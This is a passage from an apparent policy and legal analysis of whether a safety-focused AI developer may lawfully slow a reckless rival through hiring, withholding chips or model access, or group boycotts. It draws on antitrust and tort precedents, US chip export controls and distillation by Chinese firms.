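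Uber's recruitment of Lyft drivers in 2014 was much closer to sabotage. Its contractors booked Lyft rides to persuade the drivers to work for Uber, earned up to $750 for each recruit, and used disposable phones to avoid detection. The Verge's *Lyft says Uber's recruiting tactics caused drivers to lose money* reports Lyft's claims that recruiters cancelled about 85% of the rides they ordered, and that while they were active, drivers' hourly earnings fell from the usual $36.20 to $18.60 in Orange County, but by only 12% in San Francisco. Uber denied cancelling rides intentionally. If Lyft's figures are right, the cancelled rides wasted its drivers' time even if none of them switched to Uber. Lyft survived and in August 2026 announced a record 30 million active riders (Lyft, 2026), though nobody knows how large it would be without Uber's campaign.

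Meta's 2025 recruiting drive involved fewer people and far more money. Altman described signing bonuses of up to $100 million, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a report that Meta paid more than $200 million to hire Ruoming Pang from Apple. Meta recruited several prominent OpenAI researchers, but at least two returned within weeks. OpenAI raised pay to keep others and still released GPT-5 that August. A year later, its GPT-5.6 was capable enough to alarm the US government. If Meta's offers slowed OpenAI, the delay was too short for outsiders to see.

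A frontier developer with thousands of employees would have to lose more than a thousand of them to match the share of staff that Carnegie Mellon lost. A few people who know how to run the largest training runs may matter more than other employees, but a developer will also pay the most to keep them. Very large offers also attract newcomers to AI research, which may eventually speed up the whole field.

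### Hiring R's safety team

So far in the example, hiring from R has changed only R's speed. But if S hires the people who test R's models for dangerous behaviour, R may go just as fast and take less care. Suppose R's chance of being first stays at 0.5, but its chance of causing a catastrophe if it is first rises from 0.3 to 0.4. That adds 0.05 to the overall risk.

The new staff would make S safer, but S contributes only 0.02 to the overall risk. Even if R's safety team made S perfectly safe, hiring them would do net harm if it raised R's chance of catastrophe by more than four percentage points. A safety-motivated S should therefore be more reluctant to hire R's safety staff than R's other engineers, even though the safety staff are the most likely to want to join.

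This assumes that R listens to its safety team. If R's managers ignore it, the team does more good at S. Some safety work also makes a developer faster. Christiano and other safety researchers developed a way to train models on human feedback that later helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT. Before making an offer, S would have to find out what the team has stopped R from doing, but the team can't reveal much of that without breaking confidentiality.

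### Whether careful people should leave R

Anyone who urges safety-minded people to quit R or refuse to join it faces the same problem. In 2024 Raymond Arnold, a writer on the forum LessWrong, called on the careers organisation 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board, arguing that the company had broken its safety commitments. 80,000 Hours kept listing OpenAI's safety and security jobs, saying that such work could still reduce the danger.

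People who favour leaving can argue that skilled employees help R whatever their intentions, and that their presence reassures recruits and regulators. A resignation can also warn the public. Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, and wrote that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. He has since criticised the industry more freely than he could have as an employee. But he didn't present the danger as specific to OpenAI, because he thought even a responsible developer would face rivals willing to cut corners.

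The best argument for staying is that someone cautious will be on duty when things go wrong. The attack on Hugging Face might not have happened if OpenAI's responders in June 2026 had included a more cautious person. The letter in which 1,134 AI company staff asked for a way to pace AI also got attention because its signers still worked in the industry.

The example shows how easily a mass departure could backfire. Suppose the careful employees all leave R, which cuts its chance of being first from 0.5 to 0.4, and the other developers gain in proportion. The overall risk falls by 0.008, but if losing them raises R's chance of causing a catastrophe by just two percentage points, that benefit is gone. If they all join S and it gains everything R loses, it would take a rise of five points to cancel the benefit. Where people go matters, and those who resigned in 2025 and 2026 made different choices.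 Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's work on how ChatGPT responds to users in distress, left at the end of 2025 and joined Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril" and planned to study poetry.

Sharma's resignation complicates the view that careful people should gather at the most careful developer, because he left the company that many of them would choose. Caitlin Kalinowski's is easier to interpret. She led OpenAI's robotics work and resigned in March 2026 over its agreement with the Pentagon, saying that domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons had deserved more deliberation. Someone who resigns over a particular decision tells outsiders what would have to change, and she gives up less influence over safety testing if she never worked on it. A safety researcher whose managers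 still take her advice has more reason to stay, as long as she is prepared to refuse dangerous work.

### Whom S should hire

S is safest legally if it fills a real vacancy, pays what the work is worth and leaves the recruit free to go back. Within those limits, S can let safety influence its choice between equally good candidates. If hiring an engineer lowers her former employer's chance of finishing first by 0.05, the overall risk falls by 0.01 if she came from R, 0.005 if she came from T and 0.02 if she came from U. U is small enough that losing one key person might halve its chances, so S may do more good by recruiting from U than from R.

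R will also try to fill the vacancy. If it hires a replacement from U and recovers the 0.05 it lost, the overall risk falls by a further 0.01, because U is more dangerous than R. If it hires the replacement from S, both companies return to their original positions, but with higher wage bills and more reason to distrust each other.

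## Withholding computing power and model access

R can replace most engineers within months, but it can't train a frontier model without tens of thousands of specialised chips. It buys these from a chip maker or rents them from a cloud provider. Its programmers may also use other developers' models to write code. Any of these suppliers could slow R by refusing to do business with it.

A chip supplier also has some control over who takes R's place. When chips are scarce, another developer will buy whatever R doesn't get, and the supplier can choose which one. Suppose refusing to sell to R cuts its chance of being first by 0.1, and the developer that gets the chips instead gains that 0.1. The overall risk then falls by 0.02 if that developer is S, falls by 0.01 if it is T, and rises by 0.02 if it is U. A supplier that refuses R and then sells to the highest bidder gives up this control.

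### Choosing one's customers in the United States

American companies can refuse a customer for almost any reason. In *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act allowed a soap maker to announce resale prices for its products and stop supplying shops that didn't comply, as long as it wasn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly.

The Colgate rule would also protect S if it openly refused model access to developers that failed a safety test, but S would risk losing this protection if it made agreements about the policy. In antitrust lectures at Yale, Collins (2014) listed the exceptions to the rule, which include getting customers to promise to follow the seller's policy and enlisting third parties to monitor those customers. S is safest if it publishes its condition and enforces it without involving anyone else.

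A monopolist has less freedom to refuse to deal. In *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a company that ran three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado. For years it and Highlands, which ran the fourth, had sold a joint ticket covering all four. After it withdrew, Highlands' share of the market fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. A jury awarded Highlands $2.5 million, which the trial court tripled. The judge had told the jurors to find no violation if the larger company had valid business reasons for refusing, so they evidently thought it had none.

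The Court has since kept this exception narrow. In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Trinko*, Scalia (2004) placed the Aspen decision "at or near the outer boundary" of section 2 and rejected a claim that the telephone company Verizon had broken the law by giving rivals poor access to its network. Aspen was different because the larger ski company had once cooperated voluntarily, had refused to sell to Highlands even at its own retail price, and was withholding something it already sold to the public.

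All three would probably be true of S if it stopped selling model access to R but kept selling it to everyone else. S is protected because it has no monopoly. If it gained one, it would need a valid business reason for refusing R, and stopping R from copying its models would probably qualify. R's recklessness might not, because turning away a reckless customer doesn't improve S's product or lower its costs.

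A court would also check whether the stated reason was true. A 2008 U.S. Department of Justice report, which the department later withdrew, describes how the power company Otter Tail refused to sell wholesale electricity to towns that wanted to run their own systems. The Supreme Court found that no engineering problem prevented the sales and concluded that the company was protecting its monopoly. A dominant supplier that cited safety would need to support its concerns about R with technical evidence.

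A dominant supplier takes a bigger legal risk if it also pressures others to refuse R. In 1951 the Supreme Court ruled against the Lorain Journal, an Ohio newspaper that refused to sell advertising space to anyone who also advertised on a new local radio station. A chip maker would be using the same tactic if it stopped supplying cloud providers that hosted R. Its legal position would be weakest if it competed with R, for example because R was designing its own chips.

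### Dominant suppliers in Europe

European Union law places a heavier duty on dominant companies, and courts usually presume that a company with half the market is dominant. In *United Brands* (1978), the European Court of Justice held that such a company may not cut off a long-standing customer who places ordinary orders. United Brands had stopped selling bananas to a Danish distributor because the distributor had helped advertise a competitor's bananas.

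New customers have a weaker claim. Under *Bronner* (1998), they generally must show that they can't do without what the supplier is withholding, that the refusal would probably eliminate them as competitors, and that the supplier has no objective justification. In February 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto, the court relaxed the first condition for digital platforms that their owners built for other companies to use. If a dominant developer sells access to its models through a programming interface, that interface could well count as such a platform. The court accepted that an owner may refuse access that would compromise the platform's security, but this is different from refusing because a customer endangers everyone else.

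*Hilti* (1991) suggests that a dominant supplier may struggle to justify a refusal by citing this wider kind of danger. Hilti, a dominant maker of nail guns, tried to keep competitors' nails out of its tools, arguing that the nails were unsafe. The court replied that it is not a dominant company's job to eliminate products it considers dangerous when there are safety laws and authorities to enforce them. Hilti had never complained to those authorities. A dominant AI supplier might answer that no authority has enough power to stop R, but it should at least report R before cutting it off.

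### What R would lose

A cloud provider that refuses to serve R runs little antitrust risk, since several large providers compete. But if it stopped serving R mid-contract, R could sue for breach. R could probably rent computing power elsewhere after a delay of some months. Outsiders would also wonder about the provider's motive, because Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI.

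Nvidia could do much more damage because it sells most of the world's AI chips. In the United States, R would struggle to show that Nvidia was protecting its monopoly by refusing to sell to R, unless R was becoming a rival in chips. In Europe, R could rely on *United Brands* if it was a regular customer, and Nvidia would have to overcome *Hilti*.

Another model developer has the most legal freedom to refuse R access to its models, but its refusal would hurt R the least, because R can use its own models or buy access to someone else's.

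### Anthropic's refusals in 2025

In early June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of the direct access to its Claude models from Windsurf, the maker of a popular coding tool. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed the expected purchase was the main reason, saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and also mentioned a shortage of compute. These reasons were commercial, and the withdrawal mostly hurt a company that OpenAI didn't yet own. Windsurf had only a few days to arrange access to Claude through other providers. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access after another company bought it.

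On 1 August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), Anthropic had discovered that OpenAI's engineers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while testing GPT-5. Anthropic called this a violation of its terms of service. The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI replied that comparing its models with a competitor's was "industry standard". Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

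OpenAI released GPT-5 six days later, so the refusal came too late to slow that model. The exception for safety evaluations is worth copying, because R might learn less about its own weaknesses if it couldn't test its models against S's.

Anthropic's third refusal was closer to targeted interference. On 4 September it barred companies that are more than 50% Chinese-owned, wherever they operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese law can force such companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. The Decoder adds that Anthropic worried they could use Claude to speed up their own AI development, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) says the aim was to keep a US adversary from advancing in AI. Slowing these companies was therefore part of the purpose, but the reason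 was national security rather than how carefully they built models.

The ban could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that no American AI company had restricted sales in this way before. This is some evidence that Anthropic was sincere, which the Windsurf case doesn't provide. It isn't conclusive, because some of the barred companies, such as Alibaba, also compete with Anthropic.

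### Persuading a supplier to drop R

S may have nothing that R needs but know a company that does. If S persuades R's cloud provider to break its contract with R, R can sue the provider for breach and S for tortious interference. To win against S, R generally has to prove that it had a valid contract, that S knew about it, that S intentionally and improperly caused the provider to break it, and that R suffered a loss. R's claim against S is weaker if the provider declines a new contract instead of breaking an existing one. In California, R would then have to show that S did something independently unlawful, such as lying or making illegal threats.

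The parties in such a case argue mostly about what counts as improper. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1979), a summary of the common law that many state courts follow, courts should consider S's conduct and motive, the interests of both sides, society's interest in protecting each of them, how directly S caused the breach, and the relations between the parties.

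Its commentary covers someone who interferes with a contract to protect the public, using the example of a cigar shop with an illegal gambling den in the back room. A court should ask whether the harmful practice is happening, whether the person sincerely and reasonably believes that it harms the public, whether the contract relates to the practice, and whether the person used wrongful means. S would do fairly well on the third question if it interfered with R's contracts for chips, but badly if it interfered with R's contract for office cleaning. S's main difficulty would be proving that its belief about R was reasonable.

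If S competes with R, it has a privilege to persuade a supplier not to sign a contract with R, or to end one that the supplier can cancel at any time, as long as S uses no wrongful means, doesn't unlawfully restrain trade, and acts at least partly to compete with R. S would lose this privilege if it had no commercial motive. The privilege also doesn't cover persuading a supplier to break a contract with time left to run. Telling the supplier the truth about R is much safer, because the *Restatement* doesn't treat truthful information as improper interference.

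An English court once accepted a moral justification for inducing a breach of contract. In *Brimelow v Casson* (1924), the manager of a touring burlesque company paid his chorus girls so little that some turned to prostitution. Representatives of theatrical associations persuaded theatre owners to break their contracts with him, and he sued. Mr Justice Russell found for the associations, holding that they had a duty to their profession and the public to stop him.

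English judges have hardly ever followed this decision. In 1905 the House of Lords had already held that honest motives did not justify a miners' union inducing breaches of contract. In *Camden Nominees v Forcey* (1940), a tenants' association urged people to withhold rent until their landlord provided the services it owed them, and the court rejected its defence. In *Greig v Insole* (1978), cricket's governing bodies tried to stop players from joining a rival competition. The judge accepted that they had acted in good faith and in what they saw as the game's best interests, but still ruled against them.

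A campaign group or an engineers' union would resemble the theatrical associations more than S does, because neither would take R's customers. But the chorus girls were already suffering a harm that anyone could verify. The same defence would be much harder to apply to a catastrophe that R has a 0.15 chance of causing.

### What chip export controls did to Chinese developers

The US government has made by far the largest attempt to withhold computing power from AI developers. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, a policy that Amodei says Anthropic has supported. The controls apply to every company headquartered in China rather than to a single developer, and the government justifies them on national security grounds. They have changed repeatedly. In January 2026, for instance, the government stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such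 as Nvidia's H200 and began reviewing applications case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is the usual evidence that a target can manage with less computing power. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the export controls. To save compute, the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Critics of the controls concluded that the shortage of chips had led Chinese engineers to work more efficiently. Defenders of the controls replied that the H800 was a loophole, which the government closed in October 2023, and that American developers could use the same methods on many more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

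Smuggling has weakened the controls too. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide that nobody can say precisely how much compute the controls have withheld.

Switching to Chinese chips is a slower way for Chinese developers to get around the restrictions. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's, which delayed the model. By November 2026 Alibaba was selling a chip that it called the most powerful in China, but a researcher quoted in ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) said Chinese developers were still "heavily dependent" on Nvidia's best chips.

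Many of them used those chips legally by renting time in data centres abroad. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an end to this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send chips to any data centre they know provides Chinese companies with compute above a set limit. That limit equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far too few to train a frontier model.

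ABC News cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that chips rented abroad could make up about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If the total were doubling every year, losing a third would set it back by seven months. The real delay would be shorter if Chinese companies found replacements, and longer if the rented chips were better suited to training than the rest.

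The first effects are consistent with a delay on this scale. Tencent's president told investors that everyone in China now had less advanced compute and that the company's next models would probably take longer to train. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly for a year and return to its previous pace in 2028. Companies have little reason to tell investors false bad news, though they may blame US policy for problems of their own making.

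These are still forecasts. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. The research group Epoch AI found that the gap averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, so if the two figures are comparable, the new rule may not widen it much.

Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, concedes that the controls could limit access to advanced compute but says they could also speed up the move to Chinese chips. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) reports a similar view from experts, who expect less access in the short term and a stronger incentive to build alternatives. If both effects are real, the controls work best for someone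 who needs a delay soon, and they become less useful as China's chip makers improve.

### Naming a single developer

The US government also keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, a Beijing developer, saying that the company was helping to modernise China's military. This is the closest case to a state cutting off one developer's compute, and it didn't stop Zhipu. Over the following year the company released several strong models. In January 2026 it raised more than $500 million by going public in Hong Kong and released an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei's chips. But all Chinese developers already faced the general export controls, so being added to the list probably restricted Zhipu only a little further. Its success is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a company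 that lost its chips overnight.

Listings can also provoke retaliation. In September 2025 the US government extended the list to cover companies at least half owned by those on it. Within two weeks, China announced new limits on exports of rare earths, which chip makers and many other industries need. In November both governments suspended their measures for a year. A developer on the list could reasonably conclude that its treatment depended on trade negotiations rather than on anything it did about safety.

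### Distillation

A developer short of chips can save compute by distillation, in which it sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model (2025), a smaller model trained on R1's answers solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same smaller model solved 47.0% when the researchers instead trained it by trial and error.

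Refusing to sell access to a model doesn't reliably prevent copying. In February 2026, five months after its ban on Chinese-owned companies, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. American developers have since begun to share information about such attempts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). It isn't clear how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from copying, so it's hard to predict how much they would lose if it stopped. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that they have long relied on both distillation and foreign chips, so losing both at once may hurt them more than losing either did before.

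Distillation helps a follower stay close to the leader but is much less useful for overtaking it, because the follower needs a stronger model to copy. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader skips precautions because a follower is close behind. So when S is ahead, it has a better safety argument for protecting its models from copying than for most other ways of slowing a rival, provided it uses the longer lead to work on safety. S can also protect its models without anyone's permission.

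## Several companies acting together against one

R can usually survive one refusal by using its own models or renting from another cloud provider. To slow R much, several companies have to refuse it at once, and the obvious way to arrange that is by agreement. American lawyers call such an agreement a group boycott, or a concerted refusal to deal.

In the United States, companies that agree to act against another can be liable under section 1 of the Sherman Act, even if none of them is close to being a monopoly. The targeted company can sue for three times its losses. It can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and the Supreme Court has ruled that an antitrust defendant can't make the others contribute.

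English competition law also forbids most boycotts by competitors. Under the separate civil wrong of conspiracy, people who combine to injure someone can be liable even if none of them did anything unlawful, provided that injury was their main purpose. Good motives help defendants under this second rule. In 1958 the Court of Appeal refused to stop the Musicians' Union from telling its members not to play at a Wolverhampton ballroom that barred Black dancers, because the union was pursuing a legitimate interest.

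Agreement matters because it removes the check that separate decisions place on each other. When suppliers decide separately, one that refuses R gives up R's money, and another that considers the refusal a mistake can profit by selling to R.

S could reply that a group often decides better than its members do separately. In the model behind the unilateralist's curse, a majority vote approves most justified boycotts and few harmful ones, but only if the voters are unbiased. R's rivals are biased, and judges are suspicious of boycotts largely because they expect this kind of bias.

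### The gas burner without a seal

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961) is the closest parallel to cutting off a developer that fails a safety test. Radiant made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities, pipeline companies and rival burner makers, tested burners for safety, usefulness and durability and put a seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant submitted its burner twice and never got the seal. According to its complaint, utilities in the association then refused to supply gas for the burner, so nobody wanted to buy one. Radiant sued the association and ten of its members, alleging that its burner was safer and more efficient than some that had the seal, and that competitors influenced the tests.

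Two lower courts threw the case out. The appeals court thought that Radiant had to show harm to the public and hadn't shown any appreciable fall in overall sales of gas burners. The Supreme Court reversed in a short unsigned opinion. It relied on *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), in which a small San Francisco appliance shop accused the department store next door of getting manufacturers to stop supplying it. In both cases the Court held that a boycott of this kind is illegal by its nature, so a judge doesn't have to ask whether the public suffered, even if the victim is so small that its loss would make little difference to the economy.

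R needs compute to run its models, just as Radiant's customers needed gas to run their burners. If S and T wrote a safety test, R failed it, and the cloud providers agreed to cut R off, R could make many of the same legal claims that Radiant did.

S would point out that its own test was fair, whereas Radiant had alleged a biased one. The justices decided only that Radiant's allegations, if true, described a violation, so nobody knows how they would have ruled if the burner really had been dangerous. But their reasoning depends on the refusal to supply gas, not on the quality of the testing. R would quote their statement that Radiant couldn't sell its burners, "whatever may be their virtues", if customers couldn't get gas for them.

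### Dress designers who policed copying

S might also argue that someone has to act because the law doesn't yet forbid what R is doing. Dress designers tried a similar argument in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941). Other manufacturers were copying their designs and selling the copies cheaply, and copyright and patent law gave the designers little protection. The Guild's members, who sold more than 60% of the more expensive dresses, agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies. About 12,000 retailers signed up, many of them under threat of losing their supply. The Guild sent shoppers to inspect the stores, fined members who broke the rules, and ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy.

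The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the Guild. The Court objected that the Guild had set itself up as a private government, with its own rules and courts, and said that manufacturers couldn't combine to punish copying even if it had been illegal in every state. So even if S and T proved that R had broken a safety law, they could report the violation but couldn't jointly penalize R for it.

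### When a boycott is illegal whatever the reason

Courts have since become more willing to consider the members' reasons for a boycott. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops expelled one member without a hearing. The Supreme Court refused to apply the per se rule. The expelled shop lost its share of the profits but could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices, and it had not shown that the cooperative controlled anything the shop needed to compete.

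According to the Court, the boycotts it had condemned per se usually involved competitors joining to cut a rival off from suppliers or customers it needed. These competitors often held a dominant position or controlled something essential, and they usually had no plausible argument that the boycott made the market more efficient or competitive.

The difficulty for S is that, under US law, the boycotts most likely to work are also the most likely to be illegal. A boycott that denies R only model access would probably escape the per se rule because R can manage without that access, but for the same reason it would barely slow R. Denying R nearly all compute would slow it a great deal, but the members' control of something essential would expose the boycott to automatic condemnation.

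The legal test also depends on who joins. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Supreme Court limited the per se rule for boycotts to agreements among direct competitors. S doesn't compete with a cloud provider that trains no models, so if S persuaded one to drop R, a court would weigh the effects under the rule of reason. But several of the largest cloud providers also build models, and Google competes directly with the other frontier developers.

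S can't avoid the problem by approaching each supplier separately if it promises each one that the others will refuse too. The retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers one by one to restrict sales to discount warehouse clubs. The makers were reluctant to give up those sales unless their competitors did the same, and Toys "R" Us assured them that their competitors would. In 2000, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld a finding that the toy makers had in effect agreed with each other.

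### Whether safety is a defence

Even if R's boycotters escape the per se rule, they need a justification that counts under the rule of reason. *National Society of Professional Engineers* makes this difficult, because the Supreme Court held there that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that judges could not ask whether competition was good or bad.

S could argue that its case is different because the engineers banned price competition on every project, safe or not, while S wants to exclude one product that failed a test. A test can also help competition by giving customers information they can't easily get for themselves. But that argument works best for dangers to the customer, such as a burner that might explode in the buyer's house. R mostly endangers strangers. A benefit to strangers doesn't improve competition for R's customers, so under the usual rule it wouldn't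 count, however large.

S's best precedent is the dispute over the American Medical Association's boycott of chiropractors. According to Judge Getzendanner's opinion in *Wilk v. American Medical Ass'n* (1987), the association set up a Committee on Quackery in 1963 to contain and eliminate chiropractic, which it labelled an unscientific cult in 1966. Under its code of ethics, doctors were not to associate professionally with unscientific practitioners, so they could no longer refer patients to chiropractors, do laboratory work for them or teach them. Four chiropractors sued in 1976.

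A jury found for the doctors, but in 1983 the Seventh Circuit ordered a new trial and worked out what it called a patient care defence. It declined to apply the per se rule to a canon of medical ethics that was "surely not frivolously" about scientific method. The chiropractors first had to show that the boycott restricted competition. The doctors' association could then escape liability by proving all four of these things:

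1. It was genuinely concerned about scientific method in the care of its doctors' own patients.
2. This concern was objectively reasonable.
3. The concern was the dominant motive for the ethical rule and for the steps taken to enforce it.
4. Nothing less restrictive of competition would have dealt with the concern adequately.

At the second trial, Getzendanner accepted the first and third points, though she had doubts about how sincere the association was. The association lost on the other two. When the Seventh Circuit upheld the decision in *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, Judge Manion (1990) explained that the association hadn't shown that its concern was reasonable throughout the boycott, from 1966 to 1980. It also hadn't shown that it needed a nationwide conspiracy to eliminate a licensed profession, since it could, for example, have tried to educate the public.

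The doctors lost even though a court decided that they had acted mainly for their patients' sake. S would face a harder version of the same test. It would have to prove that its estimate of R's danger was reasonable, and that it stayed reasonable for as long as the boycott lasted. If R improved its safeguards in the second year and S and T carried on, they could lose the defence even if they had been right in the first year. They would also have to explain why they hadn't published R's test results or gone to a regulator instead.

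S might not get to use the defence. The Seventh Circuit ordered the new trial because the first jury was allowed to consider the public interest in general, when it should have considered only the doctors' concern for patient care. S's concern about a catastrophe is a general public interest. The court was also making an allowance for a learned profession, whereas AI developers are ordinary businesses. A court in California also needn't follow the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

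The evidence in *Wilk* should also worry anyone planning a boycott. In a confidential 1971 report, the Committee on Quackery told the association's trustees that it wanted other medical groups to join the campaign, partly to weaken the argument that the campaign was about money. A judge would take much the same view of a message from S to T suggesting that a campaign group be the public face of their complaint about R.

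### The European public-interest test

European judges have been more open to justifications unrelated to competition. In *Wouters* (2002), the European Court of Justice upheld a Dutch bar rule that stopped lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The rule restricted competition, but the bar could reasonably think it necessary for the proper practice of law. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), the court applied the same approach to the doping bans of two long-distance swimmers. A restriction of this kind is lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim, follows naturally from that aim and goes no further than necessary.

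This route looked promising for a safety agreement for some years, until the court narrowed it in three judgments about sport in December 2023. The best known concerned the European Super League, a proposed football competition. FIFA and UEFA, the sport's governing bodies, had threatened to punish clubs and players who joined it. The court held that the public-interest test does not apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition. A boycott meant to keep a competitor out of the market would normally count as such an agreement.

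The football case also resembles S's position because UEFA ran its own tournaments while deciding whether rivals could start theirs. The court didn't rule out prior approval, but it required transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate criteria, and FIFA and UEFA had no such criteria.

S and T could still rely on Article 101(3) of the EU treaty. They would have to prove that their agreement brought real benefits, that consumers got a fair share of them, that the restriction was indispensable, and that enough competition remained. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, benefits to society can count if the people who receive them overlap substantially with the customers in the market. Frontier AI may meet this condition more easily than most products, since so many people use it and all of them would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe.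 S therefore has a better argument in the EU than in the United States, but it would still have to convince a court that the boycott made a catastrophe less likely and that no less restrictive measure would have worked.

### What S, T and a cloud provider could do

S and T face fairly low legal risk if each publishes its own policy of selling model access only to developers that pass a safety test, and each decides for itself whether R has passed. T may even copy S's policy. But a court could still infer a secret agreement. Judges look for signs such as private meetings shortly before both companies acted, or a decision that would have made no commercial sense unless the other company did the same, and turning away a large customer can easily look like such a decision.

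If S and T openly agreed to deny R access to their models, R would have to show harm to competition, which isn't easy while R has good models of its own. S and T would still risk a long lawsuit, and they would delay R very little.

The legal risk is far greater if S and T bring in the main cloud providers. Suppose the providers agree to refuse to serve R until it passes a test that S and T wrote, R's chance of being first falls by 0.3, and S and T share the gain equally. The overall risk falls by 0.045, nearly twice as much as when all the other developers gain in proportion, because reckless U gains nothing. But because R's whole loss goes to the two competitors who wrote the test, the agreement also looks like a conspiracy to divide up R's business.

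### Open standards and verdicts by competitors

S can get some of the same effect lawfully if it gives up control of the test. An independent body could write a standard, test every developer's models against it, including S's own, and publish the results. Each cloud provider could then decide separately whether to serve a developer that failed. Courts are much more tolerant of groups that publish an assessment than of groups that enforce one. In *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989), eye surgeons sued their professional association for calling a new operation experimental. The Seventh Circuit rejected the claim because the association hadn't stopped anyone from performing the operation.

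*Wilk* supports the same conclusion. The medical association drafted a standard against unscientific practitioners and urged the body that accredited American hospitals to adopt it, which it did. Getzendanner still dismissed the claims against the accrediting body because she found that it had acted independently.

Two Supreme Court cases about safety codes show that independence has to be real, though. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive of a company that made safety devices for boilers sat on the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He helped arrange a letter on the society's behalf suggesting that a competitor's device was unsafe, and his company's sales staff showed it to customers. The Court held the society itself liable. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies recruited about 230 people to join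 the association that wrote a fire-safety code and vote to keep plastic tubing for electrical wires out of it. They won narrowly. They had broken none of the association's rules, but the Court refused to protect them from an antitrust claim.

In *Allied Tube* the Court also described the kind of private standard it favours, in which objective experts judge products on their merits under procedures that stop members with a financial interest from biasing the result. For AI, this would mean that S's staff could explain to the testers how a dangerous capability works but couldn't vote on whether R has it. R would need to know the criteria in advance and be able to appeal and retake the test.

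A 2004 federal law gives standards bodies further protection. Courts must judge their work under the rule of reason, and a body that has notified the government pays only actual damages rather than triple. The protection doesn't extend to companies that take part, so S could still owe triple damages if it corrupted the process.

### Joint action against copying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about Chinese companies that copy their models by distillation. This is the best real example of American developers cooperating against particular competitors. The stated purpose is to stop the copying, but success would also slow DeepSeek and the other companies doing it.

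In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court saw nothing wrong with competitors exchanging facts to protect themselves from fraud. Cement makers had told each other about contractors who were ordering more cement than a building job needed, in order to profit from a fixed-price contract. Developers that warn each other about fake accounts are doing something similar, as long as each decides for itself which accounts to close.

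The developers would be closer to the dress designers if they all agreed not to sell to DeepSeek. The parallel is uncomfortable because the Guild's members were also fighting copying that the law didn't clearly forbid. The developers could cite national security, and they have a better case than the Guild did if the copying involved fraud. But they would be safer asking the government to impose the ban.

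### *Buist v. Anthropic*

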